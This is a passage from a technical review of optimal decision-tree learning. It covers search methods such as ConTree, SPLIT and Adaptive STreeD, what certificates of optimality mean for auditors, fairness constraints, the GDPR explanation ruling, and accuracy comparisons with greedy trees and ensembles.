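Beyond 20 intervals, extra thresholds added a lot of running time and almost no training accuracy. The last two rows may slightly understate the benefit, since the algorithm reached its time limit on many of the harder problems and returned the best tree it had found.

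Another way to shorten the list is to use thresholds chosen by a black-box model. In threshold guessing, the developer first trains a large ensemble of one-split trees, collects the thresholds it uses and discards the least important ones. Babbar and colleagues compared this method with using every threshold, on samples of 2,000 records from four data sets. Threshold guessing cut the number of features from 3,000–5,000 to 40–60, with almost no change in the training objective.

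Zou, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees*, obtained a less favorable result with the same technique. On 42 small data sets at depth 2, the trees that DL8.5 found for the guessed thresholds averaged 83.9 percent training accuracy. CART, which could use every threshold, averaged 84.1 percent, and the true optimum was 84.7 percent. At depth 3, DL8.5 and CART were nearly equal, at 88.1 and 88.0 percent, with the optimum at 89.4. So a tree can be provably optimal for the guessed thresholds and still fit the training data no better than a greedy tree. The two studies may disagree because Babbar and colleagues used a size penalty of 0.01 per leaf, which limits trees to a few splits, so they need few thresholds.

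### Searching numerical features directly

Quant-BnB, from 2022, avoids binarisation. It tries splits at a few quantiles of each feature, such as the median, uses the results to rule out ranges of thresholds, and then searches the remaining ranges more closely. But it can take hours to find a tree of depth 3, and its developers advise against using it for deeper ones.

Brita, van der Linden and Demirović (2025), in *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound*, made the search much faster with an algorithm called ConTree. It relies on the fact that neighbouring thresholds split the records into nearly the same groups. Suppose the best tree so far makes 80 errors, and the best tree with "is age at least 50?" at the root makes 100. Moving the threshold sends some records to the other side, and each of them can reduce the total by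 at most one error. If 20 records or fewer move, the new threshold still gives at least 80 errors, so ConTree can skip it. ConTree can skip more neighbours when the threshold it has tested gives more errors.

Two tested thresholds can also rule out every threshold between them. Suppose a threshold of 30 gives 45 errors in the younger group, and a threshold of 60 gives 40 errors in the older group. For any threshold in between, the younger group still includes everyone under 30 and the older group still includes everyone aged 60 or over, so the total is at least 85, which is worse than 80. ConTree always tests the middle of a remaining range first, because testing a threshold close to an old one would reveal little.

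ConTree also needs its own routine for depth 2, because MurTree's stores a count for every pair of yes-or-no features. Spambase has 8,006 thresholds, and treating each as a yes-or-no feature would give about 32 million pairs. ConTree sorts the records by each feature once, at the start. For a given root split, it goes through the sorted records and updates the class counts as it passes each possible second threshold.

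Brita and colleagues report that ConTree is at least ten times faster than Quant-BnB and can find optimal trees of depth 4 on medium-sized numerical data in reasonable time. In a thesis at Delft, van den Bos (2025) developed a related algorithm, CODTree, that also finds optimal regression trees, which predict a number instead of a class.

### Good trees first, proof later

ConTree and DL8.5 are poor anytime algorithms, meaning that they may not have a good answer ready if the user stops them early. They finish optimizing the left subtree of a split before they start on the right, so a run that stops early may return a lopsided tree that is worse than one built greedily.

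In *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features*, Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen (2026) turn ConTree into an anytime algorithm called CA-ConTree. It ranks features and thresholds by Gini impurity, as CART does, and first follows only the top choices, so its first tree is close to a greedy one. In later rounds, the search may depart from the ranking once, then twice, and so on, with separate limits for features and thresholds. The hope is that the best tree differs from the greedy tree in only a few places.

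CA-ConTree proves its answer optimal only once the allowances cover every tree, which they do given enough time. In the early rounds, it searches only some of the subtrees for a threshold, yet skips nearby thresholds as though it had found the best subtrees. Kiossou and colleagues report that when time is short, it produces better trees than ConTree on medium-sized data at depths 4 and 5.

*A Generic Complete Anytime Beam Search for Optimal Decision Tree* (2025) also presents a method for finding good trees early without excluding any from the search. Some other methods skip part of the search space, such as a version of DL8.5 that considers only the few highest-ranked features at each node. This version is faster, but it may never find the optimal tree, however long it runs.

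### A proof for a short list of features

Adaptive STreeD, the method of Tu and Fan, limits which features the whole tree can use. It starts with the 20 that a random forest ranks highest, merges records with identical values on those features, and searches for the best tree. Then it keeps the features used in that tree, replaces the rest with new candidates suggested by CART, and searches again. The best tree never gets worse between rounds, because its features stay on the list.

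The exact component, Weighted STreeD, solves the problem for one fixed list. Its speedup over ordinary STreeD averaged 8 times, with a maximum of 121. It was faster in 100 of 150 comparisons, including every one at depth 4 or more. At depths 2 and 3, preparing the merged data sometimes took more time than it saved.

The proof from each finished round covers only the current list of features. Adaptive STreeD finds the best tree over all features if some list contains every feature of an optimal tree, but its output doesn't show whether this has happened. For deep trees it may be impossible, because a tree of depth 5 has up to 31 splits, and if the optimal one needs more than 20 different yes-or-no features, no list of 20 can contain them all.

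The loss in training accuracy seems small where Tu and Fan could measure it. They used five data sets with 230 to 758 yes-or-no features and up to 786,363 records. At depths 2 to 4, Adaptive STreeD's training accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of STreeD's in 60 of 75 comparisons. However, many of STreeD's runs at depth 4 reached the time limit, so some of these comparisons are with trees that were not proved optimal. The median time at depth 4 was 18 seconds for Adaptive STreeD, while STreeD typically used its full ten minutes. At depths 5 to 7, STreeD returned no trees, and DL8.5 returned trees without a proof of optimality in all 75 runs. Adaptive STreeD always returned a tree, but its average training accuracy rose only from 80.1 percent at depth 4 to 81.0 percent at depth 7, although the maximum number of splits rose from 15 to 127.

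### Exact at the top, greedy at the bottom

Babbar and colleagues' SPLIT algorithm considers all features but searches thoroughly only near the root. For a tree of depth 5, it tries every combination of splits on the first two levels and completes each one greedily. After choosing the best combination, it replaces the greedy subtrees with optimal ones.

Babbar and colleagues chose this division after studying large sets of near-optimal trees for six data sets. The deeper a split was in these trees, the more often it matched a greedy method's choice. Mistakes near the root matter more, since they affect more records and limit everything below them.

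On the eight records, trying all root splits is enough. With A at the root, the greedy method splits on B on both sides (or equally well on C where A is false) and makes no errors, so SPLIT chooses A over C. But SPLIT can still choose a bad root when the label depends on whether an odd number of three features are true. If it searches only the root thoroughly, all three features may appear useless even after the greedy completion. SPLIT may then choose a fourth feature that is only weakly related to the label, and the optimal subtrees of depth 2 below it can't make up for that choice.

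Babbar and colleagues prove that SPLIT never has a worse training objective than a greedy tree that splits by information gain under the same depth limit and penalty. This holds because the upper splits SPLIT tries include the greedy tree's. The theorem does not cover CART with Gini impurity, although a large difference would be surprising. SPLIT also guarantees that each lower subtree is optimal for the records that reach it, but not that the whole tree is optimal, and it gives no bound on how far the tree is from optimal.

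In practice, the trees were often within about 0.001 of the optimal objective. Babbar and colleagues could check this only with 20 to 25 yes-or-no features, because listing all near-optimal trees takes too long with more features. On a bicycle rental data set with 99 features, SPLIT needed about 10 seconds where GOSDT needed about 1,000. A faster version, LicketySPLIT, applies the same idea one level at a time and took about a second.

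### The moving-horizon method

Zou and colleagues go further in the same direction with a method that starts from a CART tree and tries many root splits, using CART to complete the tree each time. It keeps the best result, then moves down to the next node and repeats the process for the subtree there. It replaces a subtree only if the new one makes fewer errors, so the final tree never fits the training data worse than the original CART tree.

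The result is optimal at depth 2, because only single splits remain below the root and a greedy method that counts errors finds the best single split. Optimality is not guaranteed for deeper trees. The method also skips thresholds using the same neighbour rule as ConTree, but that rule is valid only if the subtrees are optimal, which CART does not guarantee. Zou and colleagues say the rule is a heuristic for these trees.

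At depth 3, they could compare their method with the true optimum on the 42 of 51 small data sets that Quant-BnB finished. Training accuracy averaged 88.86 percent, against 89.44 percent for the optimal trees, a gap of 0.58 percentage points. The gap for CART, which trains greedily, was 1.45 points, so the method closed about 60 percent of it. These averages exclude the nine data sets that Quant-BnB did not finish, where the gap could be larger. At depth 4, on ten small data sets that Zou and colleagues solved exactly, the method fell short of the optimum by 0.9 percent on average, compared with 5.0 percent for CART.

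The method can also handle far larger problems than any exact one. Zou and colleagues trained trees of depth 8 on up to 60.8 million records. Training took a little over two hours on the largest data set and about 22 hours on each of two smaller ones. For these three, they used a reduced version that searches using only a quarter or half of the records and stops before examining every threshold, so even the proof for depth 2 no longer applies. On the largest data set, training accuracy was 85.4 percent, compared with 80.3 percent for CART. But a tree of depth 8 can have 255 splits, which few people would consider readable on one page.

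### "Optimal" trees from local search

Local search, which van Dijk used for diagrams, can work very well, but it does not prove that its result is optimal. In the greedy tree for the eight records, which has C at the root and A below it on both sides, replacing C with B removes both errors. The new tree must be optimal because it makes no errors. But if a tree still made 200 errors when no single change helped, the search would stop, and nobody could tell whether a better tree existed.

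Jack Dunn, one of the inventors of OCT, developed a local search for optimal trees in his 2018 doctoral thesis. Zou and colleagues, who classify it as a heuristic, wrote their own version because the original code was not available. At depth 2, their version averaged 83.9 percent training accuracy on 51 data sets, compared with 81.8 percent for CART and 84.3 percent for the optimal trees.

IAI, the local-search tree method in van Dijk's comparison, is commercial software. Local search cannot produce a bound on the best possible tree, so the word "optimal" in a product's name doesn't guarantee that its trees come with a certificate of optimality. A buyer who needs a certificate should ask the vendor for that bound.

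## What proofs of optimality and built-in constraints tell an auditor

A vendor's tree is certified optimal if its score equals the vendor's bound on the best possible score. The certificate proves that no tree of a stated class, built from a stated list of features and thresholds, scores better on a stated objective for a particular set of training records. An auditor working for a regulator, a court or a buyer therefore needs the class, the list, the objective and the records as well as the tree.

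An auditor who has the tree and its training data can count the tree's errors in seconds, but confirming that no better tree exists requires a new search. It is sensible to use a different solver for that search, because two supposedly exact algorithms have returned trees of different quality on the same data.

### Search, model or data

A certificate of optimality is most useful when the tree is inaccurate, because it rules out the search as the cause. When a greedy tree makes many errors, there is no certificate, so the search may have missed a better tree, small trees may be too simple for the problem, or the features may lack the necessary information.

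The auditor can tell the other two causes apart by grouping the training records that agree on every feature. Any classifier, including a black box, must give every record in a group the same answer, so it makes at least as many errors as there are records in the group's smaller class. The sum of these errors across groups is a lower bound on the training error of any model.

In the eight-record example, the best tree with one split makes two errors. No two records with the same A, B and C have different labels, so the floor is zero and both errors come from the limit of one split. If nobody had recorded B, records 1 and 5 would look identical but have different labels, and so would records 2 and 6. The floor would then be two errors, and neither a deeper tree nor a neural network could make fewer unless someone collected B.

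The floor is less informative when almost every record is unique, as in data with many numerical features. The floor is then close to zero even if the labels are largely random. With such labels, a model that reached it would mostly have memorised noise.

### What a certificate leaves open

The proof doesn't cover new cases. The best of 10³⁰ possible trees will fit some noise in the training data along with the real patterns, and the solver can't distinguish the two.

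A proof of optimality also doesn't show whether the features a tree uses cause the outcome. An exact solver run on the records in Lipton's pneumonia example would use asthma as a sign of low risk whenever that reduced the number of errors, and its proof that the tree was optimal would still be correct.

A proof of optimality also doesn't account for omitted features, because the solver compares only trees that use the columns it has. Leaving out a sensitive column such as race does not rule out discrimination. Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* that features such as ZIP code and income are closely linked to race, so a tree can treat racial groups differently without testing race.

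Finally, a proof of optimality doesn't show that the objective is a good one. A tree may be provably the best at predicting arrests even if arrests are a poor measure of crime. An objective that counts all errors equally treats a missed case of sepsis as no worse than a false alarm. The developer can correct some of these problems by changing the program, and the proof then applies to the changed version.

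### Writing fairness into the program

Basic FlowOCT sends only correctly classified records through its network, so it can't count how many people the tree approves. Aghaei and colleagues therefore give the network one sink for each class and require every record to send exactly one unit of flow. The number of approvals in a group is then the total flow from that group's records into the "approve" sink, which is a sum of variables and can therefore appear in a linear constraint.

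Take the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law. It requires the approval rate of one group to be at least 80 percent of the other group's rate. If the tree approves 50 of 100 people in group 2, it has to approve at least 40 of 100 in group 1. With n₁ and n₂ for the sizes of the groups, the constraint is

(approvals in group 1) / n₁ ≥ 0.8 × (approvals in group 2) / n₂.

The sizes are fixed numbers from the data, so the constraint is linear. A second constraint with the groups swapped protects group 2. In their program for decision diagrams, Florio and colleagues compare the raw numbers of approvals instead, which works only if the groups are equally large:

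| People in group 1 | People in group 2 | Approvals in group 2 | Minimum for group 1, raw numbers | Minimum for group 1, rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 200 | 100 | 80 (impossible) | 20 |
| 400 | 100 | 50 | 40 | 160 |

In the last row, raw numbers would let the tree approve 10 percent of group 1 and 50 percent of group 2. Florio and colleagues did not test their fairness constraint in experiments.

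Most work on optimal trees limits the difference between the rates, not their ratio. The requirement |rate 1 − rate 2| ≤ δ can be written as two linear constraints, rate 1 − rate 2 ≤ δ and rate 2 − rate 1 ≤ δ. The choice between difference and ratio matters when approvals are rare. For example, rates of 5 and 1 percent satisfy a limit of five percentage points but fail the four-fifths rule.

Other definitions of fairness compare the same kind of rate among fewer people:

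- Statistical parity compares approval rates among everyone in each group.
- Conditional statistical parity compares them among people who share a legitimate feature, such as the number of prior crimes.
- Equal opportunity compares them among people who deserve approval, such as borrowers who repaid.
- Predictive equality compares them among people who do not deserve it.
- Equalized odds combines equal opportunity and predictive equality.

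All these constraints require the training data to record each person's group. The developer can still leave that column out of the features, so the tree itself need not use it.

### Three ways to be fair to eight people

Suppose the eight records are applicants, "positive" means qualified, and C separates them into two groups of four. Three of the applicants with C are qualified, but only one without C is. The error-free tree, which splits on A and then B, approves exactly the qualified applicants, so it satisfies equalized odds. But it approves 75 percent of the group with C and 25 percent of the group without C, so it fails the four-fifths rule.

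With groups this small, the four-fifths rule requires equal numbers of approvals. That takes at least two mistakes, and several trees of depth 2 manage it with exactly two:

| Tree approves applicants with | Approved records | Qualified but refused | Unqualified but approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A true and B false | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | none |
| any values except A and B both true | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8 | none | 7, 8 |
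| A true and C false, or A false and B true | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 1 | 6 |

Each of these trees is optimal if the objective counts only errors. One achieves parity by rejecting two qualified people from the better-off group, and another by approving two unqualified people from the worse-off group. The tree in the last row splits on C, so it explicitly applies different rules to the two groups. An auditor can tell at once which of these happened by reading the tree, but not from knowing only that the solver met the parity limit and proved the tree optimal.

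### When one class is rare

When one class is rare, the most accurate tree may be useless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 borrowers default. A tree that flags 20 borrowers and catches 8 of the 10 defaulters makes 14 errors. A tree that flags nobody makes 10, so it is more accurate, although most lenders would find the first tree far more useful. With defaults as the positive class, the first tree's F1-score is 2 × 8 / (10 + 20) = 0.53, and the second's is zero.

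Requiring a minimum F1-score of 0.5 is easy, because the constraint

2 × (defaults caught) ≥ 0.5 × (10 + borrowers flagged)

multiplies variables only by fixed numbers. Maximising the score F requires the binary encoding of Tu and colleagues, in which each binary digit of the number of borrowers flagged has a variable g that equals F if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. The program then contains the constraint

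10F + 16g₁₆ + 8g₈ + 4g₄ + 2g₂ + g₁ + … ≤ 2 × (defaults caught).

For the tree that flags 20 borrowers, 20 = 16 + 4, so g₁₆ and g₄ equal F and the rest are zero. The constraint becomes 30F ≤ 16. Since the solver maximises F, it sets F to 16/30 ≈ 0.53, the correct score.

Aghaei and colleagues suggest simpler alternatives. A developer can require the tree to catch, say, 80 percent of defaults, or maximise accuracy on whichever class the tree predicts worse. By that last measure, the tree that flags nobody scores zero and the other tree scores 80 percent. A certificate that a tree is optimal for one of these objectives doesn't show that it is optimal for the others.

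### What fairness costs in accuracy

Jo and colleagues added fairness constraints to FlowOCT to create FairOCT, and trained trees of depth 1 to 3 on data about reoffending (COMPAS), income (Adult) and credit (German). They set the maximum allowed gap between groups at values from 1 to 55 percentage points. On COMPAS, test accuracy ranged from 55 to 68 percent and the gap from 0 to 25 points. On Adult, accuracy varied by at most five points.

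At the lower end of the COMPAS range, a tree is only 55 percent accurate. About 54 percent of the records belong to the larger class, so a single leaf that predicts that class would do almost as well. It would also satisfy every parity limit, since it treats everyone alike. An auditor should therefore always compare a "fair" tree with a constant prediction.

At equal gaps, the best complex models were on average 4.2 points more accurate than FairOCT. Because the comparison holds the gap fixed, this difference comes from using a small tree rather than from fairness. Part of it may also come from an unfinished search, since the solver did not finish at depth 3 within three hours, and Jo and colleagues cut the Adult training data to 2,700 records to make the problem manageable. The average also leaves out gaps that only one side reached. FairOCT regularly produced trees with gaps below five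 points, which the other methods rarely did.

Sometimes a fairness constraint does not lower accuracy. Van der Linden's dissertation, *Optimal Decision Trees* (2026), reports the fairness gap for the best unconstrained tree of depth 3 on 12 data sets. On six of them, the gap in the training data was already five points or less, so a five-point limit would not have changed the optimum.

### What fairness costs in time

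Fairness constraints are hard to handle with dynamic programming because it solves the left and right subtrees separately, but a subtree that favours men may be acceptable if another favours women equally strongly. Van der Linden's algorithm, DPF, therefore keeps several candidates for each subtree and calculates how far the rest of the tree could shift the gap between men and women. Suppose the gap may be at most one point, and a subtree favours men by six. If the rest of the tree can favour women by at most four, a gap of at least two points will remain, so DPF can discard the subtree.

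With a one-point limit, van der Linden measured these times on a single processor thread:

| Data set | Records | FairOCT, depth 2 | DPF, depth 2 | DPF, depth 3 | DPF, depth 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student-Mathematics | 395 | 284 s | under 1 s | under 1 s | 24 s |
| COMPAS, violent crime | 4,020 | 1,594 s | under 1 s | under 1 s | under 1 s |
| Adult | 45,222 | over 1 hour | under 1 s | under 1 s | 1,012 s |
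| KDD census | 284,556 | out of memory | under 1 s | 32 s | over 1 hour |

FairOCT finished four of the 12 data sets at depth 2 within an hour, while DPF finished all 12 at depth 3 and eight at depth 4. FairOCT is still more flexible, since a developer can add a new definition of fairness by writing a few more constraints.

DPF can also list the best trade-offs between accuracy and the gap, instead of finding one tree for one limit on the gap. For the COMPAS data on general reoffending, it found all 29 such trade-offs at depth 2 in 0.12 seconds. This list is more useful to an auditor than a single certificate. If a developer says that a smaller gap would have ruined the model, the auditor can look up how many more training errors the smaller gap would have caused in the best tree of that size.

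### Constraints on new data

The solver guarantees the limit only for the training records. Van der Linden trained trees of depth 3 with a five-point limit and measured the gap on test data. The average gap exceeded five points on only two of the 12 data sets, Adult (5.1 points) and Ricci, a set of 118 promotion exams (13.4 points).

But these averages can hide large gaps in individual runs, because an eight-point gap in favour of boys cancels an eight-point gap in favour of girls. On Student-Mathematics, the average gap was 2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 8.3 between runs, so an individual tree could easily break the limit. Much of this variation is ordinary sampling noise. A quarter of the data contains about 50 pupils of each sex, so if the tree predicts that two thirds will pass, chance alone gives the gap a standard deviation of about nine points. For a quarter of the Adult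 data, that standard deviation is below one point.

A developer with a large data set can therefore train with a slightly stricter limit and expect the intended limit to hold on similar data. With a few hundred records, a slightly stricter limit isn't enough, and a test on so few people can't show whether the tree meets the intended one. The auditor should ask for the gap on test data and its margin of error.

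Van der Linden also compared DPF with two heuristics, one that changes labels in the training data and one that relabels the leaves of a greedy tree. DPF was significantly more accurate than both on seven of the 12 data sets. On the Dutch census data, its accuracy was 77.4 percent, against 68.2 percent for the relabelled trees. However, the relabelled trees had a gap of 0.6 points and DPF's trees had a gap of 5.0, so some of DPF's advantage came from using the full gap allowed.

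### The right to an explanation

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people subject to a fully automated decision have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to an Austrian court, the information she received even suggested that she was creditworthy.

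The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and can contest the result. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. For profiling of this kind, national courts may accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

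Handing over a model therefore does not guarantee compliance, even if the model is a tree. A tree with 255 splits would probably fail for the same reason as a complex formula. The court did not say whether a three-split tree alone would pass, but such a tree makes a suitable explanation easy to write. The lender could tell an applicant, "We refused your application because your income is below €2,000 a month and you have lived at your address for less than two years. With two years at your address, we would have approved it." Both sentences follow directly from the tree, so anyone who has it can check them.

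A lender with a black box could produce a similar letter by changing the applicant's data and running the model again, so the judgment does not require anyone to use interpretable models. The lender takes a greater risk if its explanation comes from a simplified copy of the black box, because where the two disagree, the letter may describe principles the lender did not apply. A certificate of optimality does not help here, since it does not tell the applicant why they were refused.

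Companies may object that explanations reveal trade secrets. The objection has some force for small trees, because a tree with four leaves gives only four explanations, and applicants who compare their letters could reconstruct the whole model. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its judgment, a company that relies on trade secrets must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. National law must not automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The judgment interprets the GDPR and does not address the EU's AI Act.

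## Accuracy against greedy trees and against black boxes

An optimal tree with one-feature splits is usually one or two percentage points more accurate on new records than a greedy tree of the same depth. The difference in accuracy between a small tree and a black box varies far more across data sets.

### From 53 data sets to 180

Bertsimas and Dunn published the best-known early comparison in 2017. On 53 public data sets, OCT was 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate on test data than CART trees cut back to the same depth. But most of these OCT trees were not proven optimal, because the solver stopped at a time limit of 30 minutes to two hours. CART without a depth limit averaged 80.7 percent accuracy, slightly higher than OCT's 80.4 percent at depth 4.

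Later studies contradicted one another, and van der Linden and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to unequal comparisons. Researchers who propose an optimal method usually limit CART to the same tree size and find that their own method is more accurate. Others compare small optimal trees with greedy trees of any size, and some of them find that the greedy trees are more accurate. Many studies also left one or both methods untuned.

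Van der Linden and colleagues' own study, revised in 2025, uses 180 data sets from the public repository OpenML. Each has two classes, 40 to 100,000 records and at most 50 features, no more than eight of them numerical. STreeD, the dynamic programming algorithm, found the optimal trees. CART built its trees from the same binarised data, with thresholds at ten quantiles of each numerical feature. The researchers chose the tree size for both methods by cross-validation, training repeatedly on part of the training data and checking the result on the rest. They also generated artificial data from known trees to compare each trained tree with the true one.

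They used these data to test six claims from earlier papers:

| Claim | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Up to depth 4, optimal trees are 1–2 points more accurate than greedy trees with the same depth limit | Supported |
| Optimal trees offer a better trade-off between accuracy and size | Supported |
| The difference between optimal and greedy trees shrinks with more data | Refuted |
| Greedy trees stay equally accurate if the number of records grows in proportion to the size of the true tree | Refuted |
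| Optimal trees overfit more than greedy trees | Refuted, if both are tuned |
| Greedy trees put a record through about as many tests as optimal trees | Supported, except on very noisy data |

On test data, optimal trees were more accurate than CART by an average of 1.3 percentage points at depth 3 and 1.0 at depth 4. The gain was larger on larger data sets. At depth 4, it was 0.2 points (standard error 0.4) on data sets with at most 250 records, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 1.6 points (standard error 0.2) on those with more than 250. For a lender, a gain of 1.6 points would mean about 16 more correct decisions per 1,000 applicants.

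CART without a depth limit did slightly better than the optimal trees of depth 4, though not significantly, and its trees were much larger. A developer who doesn't need to read the tree therefore has little reason to train an optimal one. The study excluded data with more than eight numerical features, on which exact training would have been slower, so it provides little evidence about tables of laboratory measurements or sensor readings.

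Van der Linden and colleagues measure the trade-off between accuracy and size with a single number. They average a method's test accuracy over all tree sizes, giving trees with i leaves a weight of 1/i, so a two-leaf tree counts eight times as much as a 16-leaf tree. Optimal trees scored significantly higher than CART on this measure too, but the differences can be small. In one artificial example, the scores were 84.7 and 84.0 percent.

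### Why more data does not help a small greedy tree

With enough records, greedy trees can match the accuracy of optimal ones, but they may need more leaves. On data generated from a tree with eight leaves, CART without a depth limit and the optimal method both reached 100 percent test accuracy, but CART needed 11 leaves. With a depth limit of 4, one more level than the true tree has, CART levelled off at 98 percent after about 1,000 records.

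More records give CART stronger evidence for its first split but don't change which split it chooses. Even if the eight records with features A, B and C were copied a thousand times, splitting on C would still lower the impurity most at the root, so CART would still choose it.

CART does worse as the true tree, the one that generated the labels, gets larger, because it must choose more splits correctly in a row and cannot revise any of them. Van der Linden and colleagues increased the true tree's depth while supplying 50 training records for each of its leaves. The optimal trees stayed close to 100 percent accuracy, while CART's accuracy fell sharply. These data favour the optimal method, since a tree of the permitted size generated the labels. When a weighted sum of the features determined the labels instead, CART without a depth limit was more accurate than the optimal trees but used many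 more leaves.

On real data, CART without a limit kept improving with more records, and its trees reached tens of thousands of nodes. On an electricity price data set, it was about as accurate as the optimal tree after 10,000 training records, but its tree had over 100 leaves, compared with eight for the optimal tree.

The difference is much smaller for a single case. On the artificial data, a record passed through about as many tests in a CART tree as in an optimal one, unless more than 30 percent of the training labels were wrong. An applicant who wants to trace one refusal therefore gains little from the optimal tree, which mainly helps people who want to read the whole policy.

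### An objective that suits one method and harms the other

Greedy methods need a curved measure such as Gini impurity because counting errors leaves many splits tied. In the experiments, greedy trees grown with Gini impurity were 1.2 points more accurate on test data than those grown by counting errors. The trees grown by counting errors were also smaller, because the method often stopped when it found no split that reduced the number of errors.

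An optimal method can choose a split that doesn't help immediately, so it doesn't need a strictly concave objective. Van der Linden and colleagues trained optimal trees on 11 objectives and found nearly the reverse of the ranking for greedy trees. At depth 4, every strictly concave objective did significantly worse than every objective that wasn't.

For example, suppose a leaf contains eight records and misclassifies two. Its Gini impurity, multiplied by the number of records, is 8 × 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 3. A split might produce a pure leaf with four records and an evenly mixed leaf with the other four, which lowers the total to 0 + 4 × 2 × ½ × ½ = 2. The split therefore scores better on Gini impurity, although the tree still makes two errors and its predictions are now no better than chance for half of the records. On entropy, another common measure of mixture, this pair of leaves scores better than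 even a single leaf of eight records with only one error.

A greedy method benefits from this preference for purity because the pure group needs no further splits and the method can go on to split the mixed one. The leaves of an optimal tree are final, so the mixed leaf is not split further.

Van der Linden and colleagues also tried objectives that curve the other way. One of them, the M-loss, gives a leaf with n records and e errors the score ne/(n − e). The single leaf in the example scores 2.7 and the pair of leaves 4, so the M-loss favours keeping the eight records together. On the 180 data sets, the M-loss did not do significantly better than counting errors.

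An objective that raises the estimated error rate most in small leaves improved test accuracy by about one point, but only with 50 training records and noisy features. With 100 records or more, the advantage disappeared. The objective adds one imaginary record of each class to every leaf, so with two classes, a leaf with n records and e errors scores n(e + 1)/(n + 2). A pure leaf of four records therefore scores 0.67 instead of 0.

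### Tuning and overfitting

Critics of optimal trees have long worried that searching harder for a good fit will also find more patterns that exist only by chance. Without tuning, this does happen. On small samples from three large data sets, optimal trees with a fixed depth limit of 3 had lower test accuracy than CART trees with the same limit.

The same depth limit does less to prevent overfitting in an optimal tree than in a CART tree. CART wastes some of its splits, so its tree of depth 3 fits the training data less closely than a tree of that depth could. The optimal method uses every split to remove training errors, and when data are scarce, some of those errors are noise. It also reaches CART's accuracy with a smaller tree, so a fair comparison has to tune tree size separately for each method. When van der Linden and colleagues tuned both, the optimal trees no longer overfitted more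 than CART's, even with noisy labels.

They compared six ways of tuning the trees: varying the depth limit, the number of splits, the size penalty λ, the smallest permitted leaf, a penalty on the average number of tests per record, or the number of imaginary records added to each leaf. On the real data, all six improved accuracy over no tuning, and none was significantly more accurate than the others overall. Tuning the depth was fastest but gave slightly larger trees. On artificial data with wrong labels, varying the smallest permitted leaf or the penalty on tests per record did worse than the rest.

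A developer who can accept a tree of depth 4 should treat 4 as the maximum and use cross-validation to check whether the data support that many splits. The certificate of optimality covers only the final search, not the choice of tree size.

### Exact thresholds, and a different meaning of "optimal"

The 180-data-set study limits optimal trees to ten thresholds per numerical feature, which may reduce their accuracy. ConTree searches all thresholds, so its results help estimate the loss. On 16 numerical data sets at depth 3, Brita and colleagues found that ConTree's trees were on average 5 points more accurate on test data than CART's, but only 0.7 points more accurate than optimal trees built from a coarse list of thresholds. Most of the gain over CART therefore came from searching over whole trees rather than from finer thresholds.

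Five points is much more than the 1.3 points in the larger study. The choice of data may explain part of the difference. Seven of the 16 data sets have between four and 12 classes, while all 180 in the larger study have two. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, so if CART makes an unhelpful split on data with seven classes, it may have no leaf left for one of the classes.

Others object to the word "optimal", which *MAPTree* (Sullivan, Tiwari and Thrun, 2023) puts in quotation marks in its subtitle. Their method starts with a prior, meaning assumptions about which trees are plausible before anyone sees the data, and finds the most probable tree given the prior and the training records. On 16 real data sets, it either beat the methods they compared it with or did about as well with much smaller trees. It also handled noise better on artificial data, and it provides its own certificate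 of optimality.

The objection is fair, since classifiers are trained to predict labels that aren't already known. But MAPTree's certificate is no closer to a guarantee about new cases, because it depends on a chosen prior. Van der Linden and colleagues tested the part of MAPTree's objective that scores the leaves, and it did significantly worse than counting errors. They tuned tree size instead of using the prior, so they didn't test the whole method. They also list the *MAPTree* experiments among those that tuned neither the optimal nor the greedy trees properly, which could account for some of the difference in size.

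### Optimal trees among other interpretable models

Billa and colleagues compared seven kinds of interpretable classifier on 79 two-class data sets, using the F1-score on held-out records. The seven included GOSDT, the optimal method with a penalty for each leaf, and greedy trees of depth 6 or less. The greedy trees scored only slightly higher than GOSDT's trees, which had far fewer nodes but took about 100 times as long to train.

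This looks worse for optimal trees than the 180-data-set study, but that study limited the greedy trees to the size of the optimal ones, and Billa and colleagues did not. Their result resembles the earlier finding that a larger greedy tree can match a small optimal one.

Comparing the models by F1-score may also have put GOSDT at a disadvantage, since it is trained to minimise errors. Billa and colleagues found its results distinctly sensitive to class imbalance. The comparison included no optimal trees trained to maximise the F1-score directly.

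The explainable boosting machine, an additive model, had a small lead over all the other methods. Someone who wants an accurate model that a person can inspect should therefore consider more than trees, although following one of this model's predictions requires adding up values from a curve for every feature. Naive Bayes, an old probabilistic method, did poorly, and the ranking of the remaining methods was not stable. Billa and colleagues tried to predict which method would win from dataset properties such as the number of features and the overlap between the classes, but mostly failed, so a developer has to try several methods on the data at hand.

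### Forests, boosted trees and foundation models

A random forest trains many trees on random variations of the data and combines their predictions by majority vote. In Bertsimas and Dunn's comparison, random forests averaged 85.8 percent accuracy, about 5 points more than OCT and 3 points more than OCT with diagonal splits. But on the 31 data sets with two or three classes and at most 25 features, trees with diagonal splits matched the forests, averaging 85.2 percent to the forests' 85.1 percent.

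Boosted ensembles and tabular foundation models are now stronger competitors than random forests. Boosted ensembles such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost train hundreds of trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained on a huge number of tables. Given a table of labelled examples, they can classify new records without further training.

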